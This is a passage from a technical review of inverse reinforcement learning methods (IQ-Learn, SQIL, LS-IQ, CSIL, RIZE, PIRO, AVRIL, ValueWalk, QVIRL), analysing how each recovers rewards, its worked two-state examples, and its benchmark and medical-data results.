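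| Very large | −0.75 | 0.19 | −1.81 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The last row is the least-squares reward. A very weak penalty determines only the levels, which Belomestny and colleagues choose in a separate step, and doesn't change the fit to the actions. A stronger penalty also distorts the fit. As α approaches zero, the rewards vanish, but the agent still chooses R in state 1 with probability 0.65, because state 2 offers a further choice, which the entropy bonus makes worth ln 2.

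The dynamics enter the objective through the penalty, which has the most effect when it also covers transitions that the learner collects. The likelihood gives no information about actions in states that no demonstration reached. Keeping the reward near zero in those states makes Q(s,a) close to γE[V(s′)], so actions that lead back to high-value states get higher Q-values. If demonstrated actions have positive rewards, these high-value states are the ones the demonstrator visited.

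Garg and colleagues tested whether a learner could return to demonstrated states after leaving them, using a problem with three states and 100 steps. Their single demonstration never entered one of the states, but a learner that copied it landed there half the time. Behavioural cloning scored 54 because it had no data on how to get back. IQ-Learn, which had access to the environment, scored 100.

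When transitions are random, replacing the expectation over next states with the single recorded next state biases the penalty towards value functions that vary little across the possible next states. Other squared Bellman errors are biased in the same way when estimated like this.

### What the reported correlations measure

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn came close to the demonstrator on simulated robots. On the humanoid, it scored 5,227 against the demonstrator's 5,313, while ValueDICE scored 645. Garg and colleagues also report correlations between the recovered and true rewards: 0.99 on Cartpole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, an earlier Q-learning method.

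The Hopper figure compares total rewards for whole episodes. The Cartpole figure must do the same, because the true reward there is 1 at every step and correlation with a constant is undefined. These totals show that the recovered reward ranks episodes in roughly the right order, but they are a weak test of the reward for individual actions.

If the totals are discounted, even the log-policy can pass the correlation test. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the log-policy is a potential-shaped version of the true reward. In a deterministic environment, its discounted total over an episode therefore equals the true return minus V(s₀), so the correlation is exactly 1 when the starting state is fixed. The shaping terms do not cancel this way in undiscounted totals. But Hopper and Cartpole reward every step that the agent stays upright, so their returns largely track episode length, as does the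 total of any reward with a positive average.

The correlations also come from the original environment, and the form of IQ-Learn's reward makes transfer awkward. Garg and colleagues recover a reward for each transition, r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Suppose that an agent plans with this reward after the transitions change. The value of an action is then

E[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] = Q(s,a),

whatever the new transitions are. The old Q-function still solves the Bellman equation, so an agent with the same entropy bonus keeps its old policy, just as if it had cloned the behaviour. In the example with a very large α, closing the way to state 2 leaves the probability of R in state 1 at 0.80. Averaging the reward over the original next states and storing it as r(1,R) = 0.19 gives 0.72 instead. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on dynamics prevents simple transfer, and they suggest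 training a separate reward model from the finished Q-function.

### Fixed reward targets: RCAL, SQIL and LS-IQ

Penalising implied rewards predates IQ-Learn. In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin proposed RCAL (reward-regularised classification for apprenticeship learning). It trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, treats the classifier's scores as Q-values, and penalises the size of the rewards those scores imply. Garg and colleagues recover this kind of regularised cloning as a special case of their framework.

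SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine introduced in 2019, looks quite different. It labels every demonstrated transition with a reward of 1 and every transition of the learner with 0, then runs soft Q-learning. Writing R for the implied reward, its squared Bellman errors are

E_D[(R − 1)²] + E_π[R²] = 1 − 2E_D[R] + E_D[R²] + E_π[R²].

Pulling demonstrated rewards towards 1 is therefore the same as raising them and penalising their squares. Compared with the maximum-entropy game, SQIL lacks the term that lowers the learner's rewards. Another weakness, pointed out by Garg and colleagues, is that when the learner and the demonstrator take the same action in the same state, the label depends on whose data the algorithm samples, which can make training unstable near the end.

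Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, connect the two methods. They start from a gap between IQ-Learn's theory and its code. The theory penalises only the demonstrated rewards, but this was unstable with continuous actions, so the implementation penalises the learner's rewards as well. With a weight of c/2 on each group, the best reward becomes

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (d^D − d^π)/(d^D + d^π),

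which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. If the learner visits a pair fifty times as often as the demonstrator, this formula gives −0.96/c. Penalising only the demonstrated rewards, with the same total weight c, would give −24.5/c.

The learner now minimises 1/c times the χ² divergence between the demonstrator and an equal mixture of demonstrator and learner. This divergence is also bounded, since it cannot exceed 1. Completing the square turns the objective into least squares, with a target reward of 1/c for the demonstrator's transitions and −1/c for the learner's. So c sets the scale of the rewards and the Q-values. When c = 1, the method resembles SQIL with labels of 1 and −1.

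Al-Hafez and colleagues use these targets to correct IQ-Learn's treatment of absorbing states, which it assigns a value of zero. If the learner's target is −1 per step and γ = 0.99, continuing forever gives a return of −100, while ending the episode gives a return of only about −1. The learner then has an incentive to end the episode early, even if the demonstrator never did. LS-IQ gives the absorbing state the value of receiving its target forever, which is −100 in the learner's data and 100 in the demonstrator's. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden zone ended the episode, the original version did not reach the goal consistently, while the corrected one solved the task.

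LS-IQ also replaces the usual target for demonstrated Q-values with a constant, 1/(c(1 − γ)), and clips target values to the feasible range. The constant target considerably improved results in the ablation. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only intuitively and say it biases the solution. They also noticed that penalising the learner's rewards changes which policy is best, so the Boltzmann formula is no longer exact. Correcting this with an extra network made little difference.

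On the standard benchmarks, LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. It did almost as well without seeing the demonstrator's actions, using a separate model to infer them from consecutive states.

These changes improve imitation but degrade the recovered reward. No single reward function can give the same absorbing state a value of 100 in one dataset and −100 in another. If the fit to the constant target is perfect, every demonstrated transition has the same implied reward, 1/c, except for the entropy terms that LS-IQ handles separately. We can then use the reward to identify which behaviour to copy, but not which parts of it the demonstrator valued.

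### Starting from a cloned policy

Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), by Watson and colleagues, first clones the demonstrated policy, then improves the clone with reinforcement learning, using the log-ratio of the clone to a reference policy as the reward. Cloning first avoids the adversarial game between policy and reward. A KL penalty keeps the distribution over the network's final-layer weights close to a prior, so that the clone falls back to the reference policy away from the data. The algorithm also trains an initial Q-function for this reward on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts.

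Watson and colleagues say that they recover a shaped reward and do not try to find the original one. They use a lower temperature for reinforcement learning, and so treat the demonstrator's less frequent choices partly as errors. In state 2 of the example, halving the temperature raises the probability of R from 0.90 to 0.988.

Watson and colleagues also prove that the KL-regularised cloning objective, suitably scaled and up to a constant, is a lower bound on the objective of the reward-policy game. Regularising the clone therefore achieves part of what the game achieves in IQ-Learn. In practice, they had to make several additions. Fine-tuning towards a uniform reference made the policy diverge, so they penalise the KL from the cloned policy instead. They also refine the reward with newly collected data, to stop the agent from exploiting the reward's errors in unfamiliar states.

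In a gridworld with four goals, behavioural cloning scored 0.200, IQ-Learn 0.244 and CSIL 0.257, against 0.266 for the expert. Watson and colleagues also used a second gridworld, with a single goal, and added wind after training. There, IQ-Learn and cloning both fell to 0.002, while CSIL scored 0.044 and the expert 0.052. The windy test ran the already trained policies, so it measures how robust they are, not whether planning again with the recovered reward would produce a good policy.

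Initialising IQ-Learn with a cloned policy gave little lasting benefit, because IQ-Learn's initially random rewards quickly undid the cloning. However, CSIL's dependence on the clone has a drawback. On an image-based assembly task where a clone trained on many demonstrations failed, CSIL appeared to fail too.

### Adaptive targets

Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, let the targets move. Their penalty is

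c { E_D[(R − t_D)²] + E_π[(R − t_π)²] },

where the targets t_D and t_π start at 10 and 5 and then gradually follow the average implied reward in their own data. The best reward is a visit-weighted average of the two targets plus (d^D − d^π)/(2c(d^D + d^π)), so it stays within 1/(2c) of the range between the targets. With c = 0.5, the value they used for the humanoid, the starting targets allow rewards from 4 to 11. With c = 0.1, which they used for the other tasks, the range is 0 to 15.

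Once the targets match the averages, the penalty measures only how much rewards vary within each group. Adding the same constant to all rewards and both targets then does not change the objective, so the overall level of the reward depends on the targets' starting values. This level affects behaviour when the agent can end an episode, since positive rewards encourage it to keep going. In tests on the Ant robot, Karimi and Ebadzadeh found that the starting value of t_π mattered and that t_π had to change slowly.

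RIZE reached the demonstrator's level on the humanoid with three demonstrations, where IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL all failed. Adaptive targets only partly explain this result, because RIZE also learns the whole distribution of returns and uses its mean as the Q-value, and it failed on the humanoid with an ordinary Q-network. In the Ant experiments, setting the target for either group to zero made performance worse, which supports having targets for both. But a target of zero removes the positive starting level as well as the adaptation, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting.

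The reward again becomes less informative as imitation improves. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that if the learner's visits match the demonstrator's exactly, the two targets coincide and the best reward equals their shared value everywhere.

### Keeping an explicit reward

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, return to a separate reward network r_θ. They show that SQIL and IQ-Learn both optimise regularised versions of the demonstrator's log-likelihood, and they work with the same likelihood directly. If the policy is soft-optimal for r_θ, its gradient is

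E_D[∇r_θ(s,a)] − E_π[∇r_θ(s,a)].

A gradient step raises the reward of the demonstrator's behaviour and lowers the reward of the learner's, without differentiating through a planning problem. The policy must still be updated as the reward changes, so several rounds of reinforcement learning come before each set of reward updates. The Bellman equation holds exactly in IQ-Learn, but here it holds only approximately, with an error that depends on how well that training has converged.

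To make progress reliable, Chen, Zou and colleagues limit how far the reward moves. They prove that the new log-likelihood is at least ℓ_old(θ) − Cε, where ε is the largest change in any reward and ℓ_old(θ) scores the new reward using the old policy. Choosing the reward that maximises this bound ensures that the likelihood never falls.

The bound is always highest at the old reward, so an algorithm that maximised it exactly would never change the reward. Changing every reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), while C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)². For two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, the gain is at most 20ε and the deduction is about 111,000ε. The practical algorithm, PIRO, does make progress, but the theorem does not cover it because PIRO replaces C with an adjustable coefficient and penalises the root of the summed squared reward changes.

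Its results are strong nonetheless. With one demonstration per task, the average returns were:

| Task | Demonstrator | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |

ML-IRL, an earlier maximum-likelihood method, also learns an explicit reward but does not limit changes to it in this way. It closes most of the gap between IQ-Learn and PIRO. ML-IRL and PIRO are both slower than IQ-Learn, with PIRO taking 96–178 seconds per iteration compared with 7–57 for IQ-Learn.

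The size of the gap is uncertain because the baselines' scores vary widely between papers. IQ-Learn reached 98% of the demonstrator's score on the humanoid in its original paper but 34% in this comparison. CSIL scored −107 on HalfCheetah here, although Watson and colleagues had found it close to the best method on the same robot. The papers used different demonstrations and simulator versions, and tuning may also explain some of the difference.

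An explicit reward helps reward recovery mainly because its designer can restrict it. For example, the designer can give the reward network only the state as input, whereas IQ-Learn needs a modified objective to impose the same restriction. Separating an unrestricted reward from Q does not rule out the potential-shaped alternatives. In a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward depended only on distance to the goal, PIRO recovered a closely matching pattern. Chen, Zou and colleagues also learned a reward on LunarLander, then reused it to train a new policy after adding random wind. The new policy landed successfully in most of the cases they show.

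## AVRIL: learning a reward distribution and a Q-function together

IQ-Learn and its successors return a single reward for each transition, with no measure of how well the data support it. Chan and van der Schaar object that, offline, this reward is available only at the points in the demonstrations, and only approximately. Their method, AVRIL, goes back to learning a separate reward function and represents it as a distribution, so users can evaluate the reward anywhere and see how uncertain it is.

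AVRIL was designed with medicine in mind, where an algorithm cannot experiment with treatments on patients. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, call this setting strictly batch. The learner has recorded demonstrations, but no rewards, transition model or way to collect more data.

### From the ELBO to a trainable objective

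AVRIL starts from the ELBO of Bayesian IRL,

E_q[ln p(D|R)] − KL(q_φ(R)‖p(R)),

where φ stands for the parameters of the approximate posterior q_φ, and the likelihood p(D|R) depends on the on-policy Q-function Q_R for the reward R. Several approximations lie between this expression and the one that AVRIL maximises.

The first concerns the shape of q. A neural network, the encoder, takes a state (and an action, if the reward depends on it) and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward there. Each reward has its own Gaussian, independent of the others. In the two-state example, adding 1 to both rewards in state 2 and subtracting 0.9 from r(1,R) leaves behaviour unchanged, so these rewards would depend on each other in an exact posterior, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. Chan and van der Schaar chose them for simplicity and note that a user could substitute a richer family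 of distributions.

Q_R is harder to handle. To improve φ by gradient ascent, one would draw a reward from q, plan to find Q_R, score the demonstrations, and compute how the score changes with the reward. Each draw would again require solving a planning problem, and also differentiating through every update the planning algorithm makes. The number of updates has no practical limit in a complicated environment. AVRIL instead trains one network, Q_θ, to use in place of the Q-functions of all the rewards. Chan and van der Schaar call this "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to a single reward, and they settle for one that reflects the expected reward.

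AVRIL has only one Q-function, so E_q[ln p(D|R)] becomes the ordinary log-likelihood under Q_θ. This removes the penalty for being uncertain about rewards that behaviour reveals. Suppose that q in the example gives equal weight to two values of r(2,R), 0.197 and 4.197, with r(2,L) at zero. Only their mean, 2.197, fits the demonstrator exactly. The average log-likelihood of the 80 choices in state 2 is then 16.1 lower than at the mean, and in the ELBO this penalty would favour a narrower q. AVRIL's likelihood doesn't include the penalty because it uses only the single gap between the two actions' values in Q_θ. The objective is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on ln p(D).

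At this stage nothing connects the two networks. Maximising the objective would set q equal to the prior and make Q_θ a cloned policy. AVRIL therefore adds a constraint:

E[−ln q_φ(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′))] < ε.

The TD value, δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′), must be reasonably probable under the reward distribution. A Lagrange multiplier λ moves this constraint into the objective. An exact solver would raise λ until the constraint holds. In AVRIL, the user fixes λ beforehand, so the constraint's threshold ε is not used and the algorithm never checks how large the remaining mismatch is.

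The constraint contains an expectation over next states and next actions. AVRIL replaces this expectation with the value at the recorded next state and action, so each data point is a tuple (s, a, s′, a′). The last action of a demonstration has no successor, so Chan and van der Schaar's dataset leaves it out. Omitting it matters little in a long demonstration unless the reward comes at the end.

The last approximation affects the KL term. Both q and the prior, a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance one, are distributions over whole functions. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) gives the KL between two such distributions as the supremum of the KL over all finite sets of points. AVRIL uses only the recorded points. This would lose nothing if q were the exact posterior, as *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows, because the exact posterior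 differs from the prior elsewhere only through the values at the data points. AVRIL's encoder lacks this property. It extrapolates to states that no demonstrator visited, and the KL term does not penalise q for having low variance there. AVRIL also treats the points one at a time, which discards the correlations in the Gaussian process and leaves a separate standard normal prior for each reward.

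### The objective and one training step

The result is the sum over recorded tuples of three terms:

F(φ,θ) = Σ { ln π_θ(a|s) − KL(q_φ(R(s,a))‖p(R(s,a))) + λ ln q_φ(δ) },

where π_θ is the Boltzmann policy for Q_θ. One training step, with n tuples in the log, batch size b and learning rate η, looks like this:

```
draw b tuples (s, a, s', a') from the log
for each tuple:
    fit   = β Q_θ(s,a) − ln Σ_c exp(β Q_θ(s,c))
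    μ, σ  = encoder_φ(s,a)
    kl    = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)
    δ     = Q_θ(s,a) − γ Q_θ(s',a')
    match = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (δ − μ)² / (2σ²)
F = (n/b) × sum of (fit − kl + λ × match)
θ = θ + η × gradient of F with respect to θ
φ = φ + η × gradient of F with respect to φ
```

Both networks are trained to maximise the same objective, so there is no inner loop and no minimax optimisation. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that training AVRIL is faster than using sampling methods by a factor of roughly the number of samples those methods need. Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL converged in 1–5 minutes on the control tasks described below.

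The term `match` resembles the squared Bellman penalty of the joint methods, except that the square is divided by σ². It therefore constrains the Q-function more tightly where the reward distribution is narrower.

### What the reward network learns from

The encoder's parameters φ do not appear in the likelihood, so the reward network learns about behaviour only through the λ term, which uses TD values from the Q-network. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to language models, describes the absence of φ from the likelihood as inconsistent with the ELBO, and the λ term as an indirect replacement for the missing dependence. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which also adapts AVRIL, points out that the reward normally stays fixed while a Q-network trains, whereas in AVRIL the reward changes too.

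Chan and van der Schaar compare the design to a variational autoencoder, a model in which one network compresses the data into a hidden code and another reconstructs the data from it. The reward corresponds to the code. They say the analogy is inexact. An autoencoder's second network receives samples of the code, but Q_θ never receives a reward as input, so training never requires a sampled reward to explain the demonstrations.

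The two-state example shows what the encoder receives. Take the earlier Q-values, Q(1,R) = 1.386, Q(2,R) = 2.197 and zero for L in both states, and add an absorbing state so that final actions stay in the data. The TD value for going right in state 1 depends on what the demonstrator does next:

| Next action in state 2 | Probability | TD value for (1,R) |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 1.386 − 0.9 × 2.197 = −0.59 |
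| L | 0.1 | 1.386 − 0 = 1.39 |

The average is −0.39, the on-policy reward, but no single tuple gives that number. In one visit in ten, the action appears well rewarded.

To see what the reward distribution makes of these values, hold the Q-values fixed and set λ = 1. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives

μ = (average δ)/(1 + σ²) and σ⁴ = average of (δ − μ)².

The solution is μ = −0.24 and σ = 0.78. The prior has pulled the mean towards zero. The value of σ comes entirely from the randomness of the next action, although it looks like a sensible amount of uncertainty. If the TD value were always −0.39, the best σ at λ = 1 would be zero, and the network would output a reward distribution with no uncertainty even though the behaviour does not determine the reward's level.

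More data would not change these numbers, because each recorded visit adds one KL term and one λ term, so the number of visits cancels. The ELBO, by contrast, includes the KL term for each reward only once, however many demonstrations there are.

The noise also affects the Q-function. Squared TD errors flatten the value function when the next state is random, and here a random next action has the same effect even though the environment is deterministic. The λ term includes a penalty of γ² Var(Q(s′,a′))/(2σ²), which shrinks as the Q-values of L and R in state 2 move closer together. With σ² held at its value above, this penalty and the likelihood of the choices in state 2 would balance when the two Q-values differ by 1.16 instead of 2.197. The model would then predict R with probability 0.76 instead of the true 0.9. Averaging Q(s′,a′) over the model's own action probabilities, instead of using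 the recorded action, would remove this source of noise with little extra computation.

### The KL term as a penalty on the implied reward

Chan and van der Schaar relate AVRIL to earlier methods in their Proposition 1. The proposition assumes that the prior is standard normal and that the constraint holds, meaning that the mean of the reward distribution equals the implied reward.

For q = N(μ,σ²), the two halves of the KL are

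E_q[ln q(R)] = −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½,

E_q[ln p(R)] = −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

KL = ½μ² + ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

Now replace μ with the implied reward, estimated from one recorded tuple. Summed over the data, the KL term becomes

Σ ½(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′))² + a part that depends only on the variances,

which completes the proof. The KL to the prior is a squared penalty on the implied reward, of the kind that RCAL and SQIL use. Apart from the variance part, adding the negative log-likelihood gives IQ-Learn's offline χ² loss with α = 0.5, except that a recorded next Q-value takes the place of the soft state value.

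Two steps in the argument are inexact. First, the mean does not equal the implied reward at a finite λ. In the example, the mean is −0.24 and the implied reward is −0.39. Second, squaring a one-tuple estimate adds its variance, so the squared TD values average 0.507, while the square of the implied reward is 0.155.

The proposition helps explain which reward AVRIL selects. The constraint alone does not determine the reward, since an unrestricted reward distribution can satisfy it for any Q-function. Chan and van der Schaar therefore stress the importance of the KL term, without which the reward would overfit to the policy and become pointless. Like the least-squares rule, this term favours small rewards among those that explain the behaviour.

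They also argue that tying the Q-values to a reward need not bias the policy, because cloning leaves the overall level of the Q-values in each state free for the constraint to adjust. This is true of the constraint alone, but the penalty on the size of the rewards also narrows the gaps between actions, as it does in IQ-Learn.

### The case for state-only rewards

AVRIL's users can choose whether the reward depends on the state and action or on the state alone. Chan and van der Schaar see an advantage in state-only rewards, citing theorems by Fu, Luo and Levine, who developed AIRL. The theorems concern rewards disentangled from the dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020) explains that such rewards produce the same optimal policy as the true reward under any transitions.

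They argue that a state-only reward cannot store information about where actions lead. The λ term links rewards at single steps to differences in Q-values, so the Q-function has to account for the dynamics, which behavioural cloning does not require. If the reward may depend on the action, some of that information ends up in the reward instead of the policy. They expect this to harm the policy but concede that the resulting reward may be easier to interpret or more useful for some tasks.

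Chan and van der Schaar summarise the theorems by calling a state-only reward necessary and sufficient for disentanglement. The original statements in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) are narrower. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The converse holds if the true reward is state-only, the transitions link the states as described earlier, and the recovered reward yields an optimal policy.

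The first of these conditions is doubtful in medicine, where a doctor may hold back a treatment because the treatment itself is a burden. AVRIL's output would not reveal that the assumption had failed. In state 2 of the example, the two actions have TD values of 0 and 2.197, which contradicts a state-only reward. With these Q-values, the encoder can only place one Gaussian over both, with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.66, so the false assumption would look like ordinary uncertainty about the reward.

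### Experiments that test the policy

The main experiment uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients that records their condition and treatment day by day. In one version, the algorithm predicts whether doctors put the patient on a ventilator. In the other, it predicts both ventilation and antibiotics, which gives four possible actions. The data contain no rewards, so the score measures how well the algorithm's predictions match the doctors' decisions for patients outside the training set.

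The strongest existing method in the comparison was energy-based distribution matching (EDM), by Jarrett and colleagues. Cloning does not constrain the overall level of a state's outputs. EDM uses this level to model how often the demonstrator visits the state, while AVRIL uses it to represent the state's long-run value. Of the methods compared, only AVRIL and the deep successor feature network (DSFN) produced a reward as well as a policy.

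The table gives accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last row reports a test of the reward.

| Method | Accuracy, two actions | AUC, two actions | Accuracy, four actions | AUC, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| RCAL | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.702 | 0.865 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.710 | 0.863 |
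| DSFN | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.683 | 0.856 |
| EDM | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.884 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.864 |

With two actions, the methods score similarly, and AVRIL's lead over EDM in accuracy (0.009) is smaller than the error margin on EDM's score (0.011). With four actions, the lead of 0.038 is well outside the margins. These scores show that AVRIL's Q-network predicts doctors' decisions well. The reward distribution affects them only by regularising the Q-network during training.

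The control experiments also test only the policy. Chan and van der Schaar followed the set-up of Jarrett and colleagues on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The demonstrations came from trained reinforcement learning agents. Each method received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from a pool of 1,000, with only every 20th step kept (every 5th for LunarLander). Chan and van der Schaar then ran each learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the procedure ten times.

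AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks within the 15 trajectories, though not always as quickly as methods built purely for imitation. However, it can score well and still assign poor probabilities to the demonstrator's actions. When Bajgar and colleagues repeated these tasks and tested predictions on 100 unseen trajectories, AVRIL's average log-probability on LunarLander started at about −10 with the smallest dataset. That corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000 for an action the demonstrator took, out of four available. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less certain with more training trajectories, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting when data are scarce.

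### Experiments that test the reward

To check that the reward carries useful information, Chan and van der Schaar trained a new Q-network offline on the reward AVRIL had learned from the medical data. The resulting policy matched doctors' decisions 87.5% of the time with two actions and 71.8% with four, which is slightly worse than AVRIL's own policy and about as good as cloning. They attribute part of the drop in accuracy to the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning on a learned reward, a difficulty that AVRIL's joint training was meant to avoid.

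A meaningless reward would fail this test, so passing it is evidence that the encoder learned something about the doctors' behaviour. However, the test cannot distinguish the doctors' actual reward from a potential-shaped version of it or from the log-policy, because the patients and the transitions are the same as in training.

The same doubt applies to two plots of the medical reward. In the first, the learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average intensive-care patient rises as blood oxygen falls below average. The log-policy would show the same pattern if doctors ventilate patients with low blood oxygen more often. The second plot comes from a state-only reward that is linear in the patient's measurements, while the Q-function remains a neural network. Blood pressure has the largest weight, and Chan and van der Schaar point out that clinicians regard it as an important indicator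 of health. The linear form makes the reward easy to inspect and the weight on blood pressure makes it plausible, but there is no true reward to compare it with.

That comparison is possible only in the gridworld, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. AVRIL stores both the Q-values and the reward distribution as tables. The recovered mean is highest in the correct corner and close to zero almost everywhere else. On a scale where that corner has a mean of 1.0, two cells with a true reward of 0 have means of 0.8 and 0.5.

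Chan and van der Schaar draw attention to the standard deviations, which are generally high where the demonstrator seldom went and low along the usual routes. The two false rewards have fairly high standard deviations, 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the distribution does give some warning about them. But the goal, the most visited cell, also has a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a user no more reason to trust the real reward than the false one with the same standard deviation.

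It is also unclear why the standard deviations vary with the number of visits, since that number cancels out of the published objective when the Q-values are fixed. The pattern could come from differences in how much the TD values vary, from training that ended before the rarely visited cells had converged, or from code that counts the KL term once per cell. Bajgar and colleagues note that AVRIL updates the reward distribution only for states that appear in the demonstrations, so if the distribution is stored as a table, an unvisited cell keeps its initial standard deviation.

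## Learning a distribution over Q-values: ValueWalk and QVIRL

AVRIL uses a single Q-function, which ties its reward distribution to one policy, whereas the exact posterior covers all the rewards and optimal policies consistent with the demonstrations. This mismatch is Bajgar and colleagues' main objection to the method.

Suppose the demonstrator in state 2 of the example has chosen R once, β = 1, and the rewards for L and R have independent standard normal priors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that L is the better action is then about 0.27. A single Q-function can only rank one action above the other, so a cautious planner using it cannot account for that possibility.

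In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with samples from the exact posterior on a 3 × 3 grid, where the goal was worth 10 and an obstacle −30. AVRIL's distributions were so narrow that both true values were extremely unlikely under them. AVRIL had also learned nothing about the obstacle, since no demonstration went there. A version given the transition probabilities did learn about the obstacle, but its distributions were still too narrow. In a later test on a similar grid with a much wider prior, AVRIL was again given the transitions, yet its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, when it should have been between 40 and 64.

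### Sampling Q-values with ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the Q-value sampler that outpaced PolicyWalk on small mazes, produces those exact samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves from one candidate to another, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and handles each proposed set of Q-values in four steps:

1. Compute the reward R = (I − γP)Q, where P combines the transition probabilities with a policy that favours the action with the highest Q-value.
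2. Evaluate the prior density of R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP.
3. Multiply the result by the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which comes directly from Q.
4. Use this product to decide whether to accept Q and R together.

The density includes the determinant because the prior is defined over rewards, while the sampler draws Q-values. For example, if a single state has one action that leads back to itself and γ = 0.9, then R = 0.1Q. An interval of Q-values of length 10 then corresponds to an interval of rewards of length 1, so the density needs a factor of 0.1. However, Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to the samples.

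Every step is differentiable if the policy in P is a softmax, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to make large moves that are still likely to be accepted. On the 3 × 3 grid, ValueWalk's samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's in any of the nine rewards.

The samples also show what a good approximation has to reproduce. The demonstrator's trips to the goal fit a positive reward there, or a mildly negative one if the other states' rewards are negative too and the goal offers an escape. Almost all the probability lies on rewards that make the obstacle worse than the two squares below it, so the joint distribution has a sharp edge, and some rewards are tightly correlated. Independent Gaussians like AVRIL's cannot represent the correlations, and no Gaussian can represent the edge.

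When states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the weights of a Q-network. It came close to the demonstrator's performance on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander with fewer trajectories than AVRIL. Its predictions of unseen actions improved and became more certain as the number of trajectories grew.

The sampler is slow, however, because it takes its steps one after another, each step requires gradients for all the weights, and describing the posterior takes thousands of samples. For LunarLander, Bajgar and colleagues used a network with two layers of 24 units, or roughly 900 weights, and drew 10,000 samples. Runs on the three control tasks took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with a few minutes for AVRIL. A network that takes images as input can have more than a million weights.

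### A joint Gaussian over Q-values

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, also works with Q-values but replaces sampling with variational inference. It trains one network to describe a joint Gaussian distribution over the optimal Q-values. In outline, a training step is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrated transitions and, if available, a batch of auxiliary transitions from other sources.
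2. Compute the mean and covariance of the Q-values in these states and in the next states.
3. Score the demonstrated actions, averaging over the uncertainty in Q.
4. Solve the optimal Bellman equation for the reward to obtain a Gaussian over rewards.
5. Add the KL from this Gaussian to the reward prior, and take a gradient step.

For each state and action, the network outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, a short list of numbers (four in the published experiments). The covariance between two Q-values is

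Cov(Q(s,a), Q(s′,a′)) = σ(s,a) σ(s′,a′) k(e, e′),

where the kernel k is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training can therefore make two Q-values rise and fall together by giving them similar embeddings.

These correlations are essential, because the values for L and R in state 2 may both be very uncertain while their difference is well known. The Bellman equation also links Q-values along a path. With one possible next state, the variance of the implied reward is

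σ_R² = σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ²σ_V²,

where V′ is the value of the next state. Suppose that Q and V′ both have a standard deviation of 10 and that γ = 0.9. If they are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of 13.5. If their correlation is 0.99, it is only 1.7. A method that ignored the correlation would report great uncertainty about a reward that it had nearly pinned down.

### The maximum of several uncertain values

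The optimal Bellman equation sets V′ to the highest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. Take two actions a and b whose Q-values have means μ_a and μ_b, standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, and covariance c. Define

ω² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2c and ν = (μ_a − μ_b)/ω.

The maximum M then has

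E[M] = μ_a Φ(ν) + μ_b Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν),

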